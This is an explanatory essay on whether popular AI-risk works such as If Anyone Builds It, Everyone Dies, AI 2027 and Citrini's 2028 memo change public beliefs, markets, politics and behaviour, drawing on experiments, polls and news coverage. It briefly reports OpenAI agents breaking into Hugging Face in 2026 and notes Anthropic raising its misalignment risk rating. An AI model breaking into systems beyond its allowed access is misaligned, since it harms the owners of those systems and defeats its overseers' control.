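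The overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 going up would have been about 1 in 17,000. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how an hour of any serious discussion of AI would have changed the answers. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after listening to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and the least impressed may have been the most likely to skip the second. There was no follow-up. Soares, who was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, also had an obvious interest in the result.

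People were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which made high answers more likely. If someone answered 70% but thought there was a 50% chance that governments would step in and remove the danger, they would put the actual risk at 35%.

The audience had also chosen to attend. Before the event, 93% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and afterwards 96% did. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If the organisers had surveyed people only after the event, they would have found agreement 26 points above the national figure, but 23 points of that gap existed beforehand.

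### Experiments on dates and doomsday articles

Researchers can deal with self-selection by deciding at random who sees which message. In March 2024, two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

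Taken together, three AI forecasts with different dates made people somewhat more concerned about losing jobs but did not change their views on policy, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Earlier dates generally did not increase that concern, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable.

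This experiment is the best evidence on whether an early date persuades people, and it suggests that the date doesn't. But the experiment was about jobs, not extinction, and everyone in it had to read the forecast. A title with a near date might still attract more readers, even if it doesn't alarm each reader more.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer text in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for instance as something that thinks and makes decisions, affects readers' opinions. They gave 718 people matched passages with and without such language and found that it made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all in one sitting, they gave another 97 people excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that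 of nuclear weapons.

These 97 people came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which here show how many times as probable the answers were if opinions had changed as if they had not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. But the result was inconclusive for beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the articles' warning. The readers did not become more likely to think that AI would replace human workers.

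The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, which may explain why people's answers changed. They asked the same question about society both times. They also compared the 97 readers' answers from before and after the reading, but did not compare that change with the change among people who read the neutral passages.

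Earlier studies had simpler designs. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, began testing real news items and videos on American and Dutch volunteers. Participants answered questions before and after seeing an item, as *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes. The follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, added a rating of concern from 0 to 10. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk had made them more concerned. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a change between two ratings, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

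None of these studies reports following up with the same people weeks later, which matters because an author wants readers to remember the argument when they next vote or talk to a friend. None of them tests a whole book, which most people would spend hours reading over several days.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a better-designed experiment on a related subject. It was registered in June 2026 and would show each of about 1,500 people one of three short videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third an unrelated idea from economics. The unrelated video lets the researchers subtract any effect of just watching a video and answering questions. They have not posted results. Repeating the experiment with the *AI 2027* video, and surveying participants again after three months, would answer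 many of the questions left open in this section.

### Which warnings people find compelling

Other tests, run by campaigners, compare messages with one another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

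In this kind of test, some theme has to come last even if every message persuades people. The researchers learned which warnings people prefer, but not whether anyone's beliefs changed. Three messages are also a small sample of what can be said about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that one badly written message lowered the overall score for mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy and were looking for a message that would mobilise the public.

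They also offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and have no experience to connect with an AI takeover. The researchers think people may notice a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it. All of this is plausible, but the survey did not test the three explanations. The Harvard audience heard that message and moved towards agreeing with it, though its members had chosen to attend.

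In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tried combining the themes. It played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), all four groups responded well to a story that began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, but the result suggests that people may accept a warning about the future more readily when it starts from something they already dislike.

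### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think present and future dangers compete for attention. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American. They had in mind harms such as biased decisions and faked pornography, which already have identifiable victims.

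One version of the objection is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates these steps and questions each. ChatGPT may have caused both the worry and the investment, so the worry need not have caused the investment. More investment also doesn't obviously make people ignore present harms, because a product with more users has more victims and more critics.

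A simpler, psychological version of the argument is that people can worry about only so much, so fear of extinction leaves less worry for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in America and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

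The headlines about extinction worked, in a small way. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is what one would see if 28 people in every 100 moved up by one point and the rest stayed put. The effect on views about present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of AI's present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
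|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| How likely they are within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

("Significant" here allows for the large number of hypotheses that the researchers tested, since some results will look striking by luck.)

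Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In all the groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, welcomed the result in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He thinks the two kinds of worry usually go together.

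Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiment could not detect whether hearing about extinction every week for years might gradually make people lose interest in biased hiring software. Participants could also give every danger a 9, whereas parliaments and foundations have to divide limited time and budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions. It cites other researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Hoes was also cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

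### What the news covers

If extinction were crowding out other subjects in the press, it ought to take up a good deal of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find and classify the harms in each article. It found at least one in 16,312 of them. An article could count under several headings:

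| Kind of risk | Share of the articles that reported a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

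The share of articles mentioning existential risks is about 1,180, less than 3% of the full sample. Right-leaning outlets mentioned these risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned them more often than outlets elsewhere. On these figures, the environment seems more neglected than existential risk.

The numbers are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and newspapers behind paywalls may cover AI differently. The model often put harms in different categories than human readers did. The sample also ends before the books and videos of 2025, so it can't show whether they changed the coverage. But newspapers covered the fear of losing control of AI long before those books and videos came out. *Method, Mind, and Morality*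 (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an older study of 30 years of New York Times articles that found this fear growing.

Podcast audiences may hear more about extinction than newspaper readers do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, which is popular for its long conversations with scientists and technology executives. About 11% of the conclusions (209) concerned existential risk, compared with 120 for jobs and 98 for human relationships. Guests disagreed about existential risk, with 106 of the 209 conclusions pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

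The researchers compared Roman Yampolskiy, for example, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The two agree about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. They appeared in separate episodes, so although a regular listener would hear both cases, someone who found only one episode would hear only one side. The study also covers only one podcast, whose host likes big questions.

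### Concern, likelihood and priority

Polls give very different impressions of how many people fear extinction, largely because their questions measure different things. A person can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely, or consider one likely and still care more about the price of food.

Polls get their highest numbers when they ask about concern. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The same poll found 84% concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. The 41% is not specific to AI, because respondents could have been thinking of another technology, such as nuclear weapons.

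When people choose from a list of worries about AI, they tend to choose more immediate ones. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared job loss, the most common fear in every state. Dependence on AI for thinking was second, at 56%. Worry about jobs has grown while general concern has stayed level. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

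People are also more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 46% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Asked to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% chose "concerned", and 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful".

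The most useful poll on how likely voters think AI extinction is, and how much priority they give AI, comes from The Argument, an American online magazine. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Twenty-seven per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. Only about 2% did both, so most of the people who called AI a top issue had some other reason.

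Voters may still care about AI risk despite its low ranking. With only two choices, they may have picked problems they thought a politician could solve, or ones that were already hurting them. Some may also have agreed that extinction was likely without having thought about it much, as people do in surveys. But the low ranking fits the answers to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem, where AI's standing had not changed by August 2026.

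Many more people support government action on AI than fear extinction. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not, up from 69% a year earlier. People can want regulation because they worry about scams, children or jobs, so the poll doesn't measure how many accept the case for catastrophe.

The wording of a survey question can change people's answers more than a book is likely to. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, put the case for oversight in several ways to the same 1,007 likely voters. Support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing (*The AI Safety Majority*). In a poll by another campaign group, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, people rated replacement and extinction as the top reasons not to develop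 advanced AI. Extinction ranked near the top because the question asked for reasons against development, but it came last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message was most compelling.

### Taking a story for a forecast

Popular works can also give people beliefs that the works' authors never held. Several newspapers misreported the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, but journalists' mistakes don't show what ordinary readers took from the story. No published survey seems to have asked the story's readers or the video's viewers how likely they think its authors consider the events it describes. Viewers might be more likely than readers to take the story for a forecast, because the written version includes notes about uncertainty. An experiment could easily compare the two groups.

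Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment had a related problem. It asked people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which combines two different claims. The researchers realised that the answers might also mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they asked about these separately in later experiments. People then rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, but about equal in impact. So people can distinguish how bad a harm would be from how likely it is when asked about each in turn, but dramatic titles and ten-minute videos seldom separate the two.

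Readers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a scenario because it sounds like a film. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect this happens with *AI 2027*, since its events speed up in a way most people find hard to imagine, but they have no data from its readers. Menon and Zhang's result is consistent with this. If the people who read about 2026 didn't believe it, a story set in the near future may convince some readers less than one set in 2060 would.

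## Do they change what people do?

Someone can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. The clearest sign that a popular AI story changed what people did came from the American stock market in February 2026, and that story was about a recession rather than human extinction.

### A memo from June 2028

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* appeared on the newsletter site Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. Citrini Research, James van Geelen's small investment research firm, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, in the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

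In the story, companies replace office staff with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs buy less, so the companies that sell to them cut staff too. A weak economy doesn't slow this down, because companies can spend more on AI and still cut their total costs. For example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. Later, loans to software companies go bad, and well-paid professionals struggle to pay their mortgages.

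The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", and the last lines remind readers that it is still February 2026 and the spiral has not begun. But much of the text in between looks like news, including invented headlines that name real companies and are credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times.

### What happened on Monday

The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 821 points, or 1.7%. The S&P 500 fell 1%. McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, observed that some of the worst-hit companies, including Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone, seemed to have nothing in common except a mention in the essay. Traders blamed the essay, according to a CNBC report cited in Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*.

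| Company | Fall on 23 February | Part in the essay | Explanation that reporters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | Loses customers to layoffs and fees to AI shopping agents | The essay, and fear that high earners would spend less |
| Mastercard | Nearly 6% | AI agents avoid its card fees | The essay |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Its shares fall with those of other card lenders | Fear that high earners would spend less |
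| KKR | 8.9% | Exposed to bad software loans | Trouble at software companies and at a rival lender |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | None | A new security tool from Anthropic |
| IBM | 13.1% | None | A new programming tool from Anthropic |

The 7.2% fall in American Express shares is some of the best evidence for the essay's influence. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed the fall to fear that AI would reduce spending by people on high incomes, which is close to the essay's argument. If American Express shares usually move 1.3 times as much as the market (an assumed figure), the market's 1% fall would explain about 1.3 percentage points of the drop and leave nearly six unexplained.

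The fall in the whole market is much harder to attribute to the essay. On the Saturday, President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%. Anthropic had also just announced that its Claude model could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks still use and that is very important to IBM's business. Choe (2026) covered the day for the Associated Press in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* without mentioning the essay.

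The 800-point figure also exaggerates the fall. The Dow is the sum of 30 share prices divided by a fixed number, recently about 0.16, so a $1 fall in any of the shares lowers the index by about six points. IBM, which has no part in the essay, fell by $33.78 a share, and that accounts for roughly 200 of the 821 points.

Investors were already nervous about AI before the essay appeared. Ten days earlier, on 12 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% over similar fears, a larger drop than Monday's, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. On Tuesday, the index recovered nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss after the chip-maker AMD announced a large deal with Meta, according to Newsday (2026).

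The timing on Monday is ambiguous. McLean writes that almost all the damage came in the first hour of trading. But Sosnick (2026) notes in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened roughly level and briefly rose, although the essay had been circulating since Sunday. Some investors may have waited to see whether others would sell.

Estimates of the money lost also vary. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* gives $300 billion and McLean gives $700 billion. American shares were worth very roughly $70 trillion, so a 1% fall comes to about $700 billion. The higher estimate is about what the whole market lost that day, for all reasons combined.

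The essay probably caused much of the unusual fall in the share prices of a few payment and delivery companies, and a smaller, unknown part of the wider market's fall. Van Geelen gave a similar account to Bloomberg, saying that the essay had given investors who were already worried something to focus on. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, wrote that the essay "may have played a role" and compared it with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which is said to have sent thousands of Americans into a panic. The historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and the essay's effect may have been exaggerated too.

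### Interests, replies and imitations

Citrini sells investment research, and a free essay with 10 million views on X was good advertising, whatever its purpose. Van Geelen said he would not have made it free if he had expected it to move share prices. Shah said they wanted to help prevent the events in the story. The essay names Shah's firm, LOTUS, and recommends two companion pieces by Shah. It does not say whether either author owned shares in the companies it mentions or had bet against them, which investors usually want to know. The omission is not evidence that they profited from the fall.

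Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within two days. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), Frank Flight pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was steady. He argued that even if AI can improve itself quickly, companies adopt new technology slowly. Replacing office workers all at once would also require far more computing power, which would raise its price and make people cheaper than AI again for some tasks.

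Flight's main objection comes from national accounting. Everything an economy produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. This is a fair warning against the essay's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that never reaches households. But it doesn't rule out the essay's scenario, in which investment in AI supports output at first and output is falling too by the middle of 2027. The scenario depends on whether investment, taxes and government payments would make up for lost wages, and the accounting rule can't settle that because it holds either way.

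Some coverage treated the story as a description of the present. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that Citrini insisted software and consulting jobs were "currently collapsing", and contrasted this with Flight's figures. Citrini's essay sets that collapse in late 2026, months after publication, so hiring figures from February could not refute it. Lichtenberg also presented the other side, describing the "Engels' pause", a period in industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages did not.

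Others adapted the title. Flight changed the year in it. Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, kept the year and the memo form but imagined unemployment of 3.1% and an S&P 500 above 12,000. A reader of The East is Read, a newsletter about China, posted a version written by the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, in which America suffers the crisis and Chinese employment stays stable.

### Readers in Washington

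Politicians have noticed the extinction stories. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Vance remained unconvinced that America should stop. Asked whether the government might have to pause AI, he said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause as well.

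MIRI says that members of Congress have called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* valuable. This is some evidence of influence, since many books sent to Congress go unread, but it is MIRI's own report, and politicians can praise a book without agreeing to do anything. Senator Bernie Sanders went further by recording and publishing a meeting with Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo, which gave their views a new audience.

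In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a Reason article that November, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law. The bill resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a year earlier, and its sponsor had met them, so it is reasonable to suspect that they influenced it somewhat.

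But Sanders was worried before the book came out. In July 2025 he told Gizmodo that knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI, and that one of them had spoken to him that day. *AI 2027* had been online for three months by then, though he did not mention it. Between the book and the bill, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Any of these could have mattered more than the book. A note from the bill's drafters or a statement from Sanders about what changed his mind would be better evidence than the order of events.

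Another bill shows that this order of events can be misleading. On 29 September 2025, 13 days after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers of the most advanced AI submit it for government testing, including for loss of control. The bill was probably not a response to the book, since the same two senators had proposed a licensing system for powerful AI in 2023 and Congress rarely drafts a bill so quickly.

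### The walkout

*Obsolete* ends by asking readers to organise, and its promotion included a walkout in October 2026. A walkout is a better test of a book's influence than a poll, because people have to give something up to take part and others can count them. No reliable turnout figure seems to be available, and there is no documented concession from a company or government as a result. Even a reliable figure could overstate the book's influence, since people who already belonged to unions or campaign groups might have walked out without reading it.

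### Study, work and distress

Some people have changed their lives because they fear AI. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for good, partly out of concern that AI might kill everyone before graduation. Blair had taken a job as a writer at the Center for AI Safety. Another student, Adam Kaufman, had left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Soares told The Atlantic that month that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around.

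These decisions came before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, and people at such universities hear about AI from friends, lecturers and student clubs as well as from books. The most direct evidence linking a popular work to a career still comes from three people who told Marcus Abramovitch that Robert Miles's videos had brought them into AI safety. A few recruits may matter a great deal to a small field, but they are easier to find than people who saw the same videos and carried on as before.

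It is hard to say whether such a decision does good or harm. Leaving university early was sensible if Blair is right about the danger, but a degree might have been more useful, even for work on AI safety, if powerful AI takes another 30 years.

Distress is less well documented. People write online that *AI 2027* or a similar story has kept them awake, but nobody seems to have measured how many readers become seriously distressed, for how long, or whether they were already anxious. The experiments on doomsday articles measured opinions, not sleep or mental health. Yudkowsky and Soares address distress in their last chapter, telling readers that the outcome is still open and that, once they have done what they can, they should get on with living well.

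### Violence

In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's offices. Federal prosecutors alleged in a criminal complaint that he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" from AI and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. A court had yet to test these allegations, but they link the attack to fear of AI more firmly than commentators' guesses could.

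A document like that can show what someone believed but not where the belief came from. The suspect could have got the idea of extinction from a book, a video, an online discussion or a company head's public statement. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public chat but had no role in the organisation. Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2023 that violence by individuals would not stop AI and would discredit those who want governments to act. The argument follows from his view of the problem, because an attack on one company would leave every other company and country free to continue.

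Very few people who hear these warnings become violent. But the warnings reach millions, so an attack can result even if the risk per person is too small to detect in an experiment with a few hundred volunteers.

### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal, in psychology, is a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants in all. They compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a less frightening message or none.

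The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. This means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, against 50% if it made no difference. Fear appeals worked better when they told people about something they could do and assured them that it would help, which psychologists call efficacy. They also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits.

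An experiment at Yale in the 1960s shows why a specific instruction matters. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more eager to get vaccinated, but hardly affected how many did. Adding a campus map with the health centre marked, along with advice on planning a time to go, made the difference, even though the students probably all knew where the centre was. About 28% of the students who got the map and advice with their booklet were vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who got only a booklet.

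Researchers disagree about what happens when people see no way to help. A common theory is that they try to control their fear instead of the danger, for instance by deciding that the warning is nonsense. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, who reviewed a smaller set of stricter experiments in 2013, found that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without advice on how to respond still had a small positive effect, and identified no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. Their result is evidence against the worry that a title like "everyone dies" makes most people do the opposite of what its authors want, but both reviews support telling readers what to do.

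By that standard, popular works on AI make very different requests:

| Work | What it asks for | What one person can do |
|---|---|---|
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Check which investments depend on assumptions that AI may break | Sell shares within minutes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Press governments for a worldwide halt | Write to a politician, or pledge to march |
| *AI 2027* | Debate about where AI is heading | Talk about it, with no clear point at which the task is done |
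| 80,000 Hours' video of *AI 2027* | Learn more and consider working on the problem | Change career, over months or years |
| *Obsolete* | Organise against the companies' plans | Join a group, whose success depends on others |

Citrini's readers had the easiest task, because they could sell shares at once, alone, and see the result on a screen. This may be why the essay has the clearest recorded effect, though its effect is also easier to measure, since stock markets publish prices every second and nobody publishes a daily count of letters to Congress. Selling a share passes the risk to the buyer but does nothing to prevent a recession.

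Someone who writes to a politician about a treaty can reasonably doubt that one letter will matter. MIRI tries to address this doubt on the book's website, where people can pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge. This way, nobody has to travel to a tiny march. But signers don't have to do anything until the total reaches 100,000, so a signature is weak evidence that someone would turn up.

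The health studies are a rough guide at best. Smokers who quit lower their own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do, and doctors agree about the danger and the remedy. But nobody can personally opt out of extinction, and experts dispute both how likely it is and whether a halt would work. Most of the studies also measured what people thought or did soon after one short message, whereas a campaign for a treaty may need support for years. Climate change is a closer comparison. In a 2009 study of reactions to pictures of climate change, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening images attracted attention but often left people feeling helpless about the problem.

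## How much should a reader discount a warning that sells?

A sceptic can argue that the success of a frightening bestseller is very weak evidence of the danger it describes, because people would write, publish and buy such books whether or not AI was dangerous.

### How much a bestseller proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how weak. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. The reader also thinks that an alarming bestseller has a 90% chance of appearing if the risk is high, and a 60% chance if it is low. (All these figures are invented.) Now picture 1,000 worlds that match those beliefs. The risk is high in 100 of them, and 90 of those have the bestseller. The risk is low in the other 900, and 540 of those have it. So 630 worlds have the bestseller, and the risk is high in 90 of them:

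(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The bestseller has raised the estimate by only four points. The result depends heavily on how easily such a book would sell in a safe world:

| Chance of the bestseller if the risk is low | The reader's new estimate that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 9% | 53% |

Nobody knows how likely a book is to become a bestseller if its warning is false. There is little evidence that alarm sells books, so the chance might be well below 60%, in which case becoming a bestseller would be stronger evidence for the warning. The chance was probably high for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because MIRI's followers already believed in the danger and would have preordered the book even if they were mistaken.

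This calculation does not support the further claim, which critics sometimes make, that a warning's commercial success is a reason to think the danger is smaller. Success could lower the estimate below 10% only if alarming bestsellers were more likely if AI were safe than if it were dangerous. With the original figures, the absence of such a bestseller would have been more informative than its appearance, because it would have cut the estimate to under 3%.

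### The reasons inside the book

The profit motive is a reason to give less weight to the fact that a book exists and sells, but not to its arguments. Someone who sells fire extinguishers has an interest in telling you that your wiring is dangerous, but you can still have the wiring checked. The journalist Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that when a book predicts everybody's death, the only question that matters is whether it is correct.

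Suppose the same reader studies the book and its critics, and decides that an argument that stands up this well is three times as likely to exist if the risk is high as it would be if the risk is low. That would raise the estimate from 14% to 33%, a much bigger change than the sales figures produced. A skilled writer can make a poor argument persuasive, so finding that informed critics can't answer an argument is better evidence than feeling convinced by it.

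Another reason to discount such a warning is that earlier ones failed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 announcement in the New Republic that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims in the early 1970s that the earth, which now has eight billion people, could not support four billion.

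People remember these warnings, as they do *Famine 1975!*, because they failed, but other warnings came true. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of early 2020, when Covid was still confined to China and news outlets assured people that talk of a pandemic was speculative. Any list of extinction warnings will contain only failures, however great the risk was, because nobody would be left to record a success.

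Alexander still sees some sense in ignoring speculative disasters. People who took every one seriously would have overturned their societies dozens of times for nothing, and the fear of overpopulation led governments to forcibly sterilise millions of people. Alexander doubts that any simple rule can identify the warnings worth heeding, but thinks it is hard to put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade below 5% or 10%.

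An author's own record is more relevant than the record of doomsayers in general. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) points out that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve him.

The failed date is a good reason to distrust any date from Yudkowsky, but the book doesn't give one. Two other misjudgements that Collier describes matter more, because they concern how AI develops, which is part of the book's subject. Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks, the basis of modern AI, would achieve much, and later admitted the mistake. He also expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but it has spent years in between.

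### Optimists and companies

Optimistic books deserve the same discount. Publishers would bring out cheerful books about AI even if AI was going to turn out badly, and Reid Hoffman, who co-wrote *Superagency*, has invested in AI companies. Readers can therefore learn as little about the future from the success of *Superagency* as from the success of a frightening book. Authors who dismiss AI as hype also have books to sell, so the same discount applies to them.

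Companies' reassurances are harder to judge, because a company knows things about its systems that outsiders don't but also has a strong interest in calling them safe. Suppose a company would call its risk low 95% of the time when it was low, and 80% of the time when it was high. After a reassurance, someone who started with a 10% chance of high risk should lower it only to about 9%. An admission of high risk would raise it to about 31%, because a company would rarely admit to high risk when its risk was low.

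Anthropic reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its summer 2025 models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In August 2026 it raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, from very low to low in high-stakes settings. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so the change went against its interest and is more credible than the earlier reassurance. But the admission was small, and Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for candour. As with a book, the evidence a company publishes deserves more weight than its conclusion.

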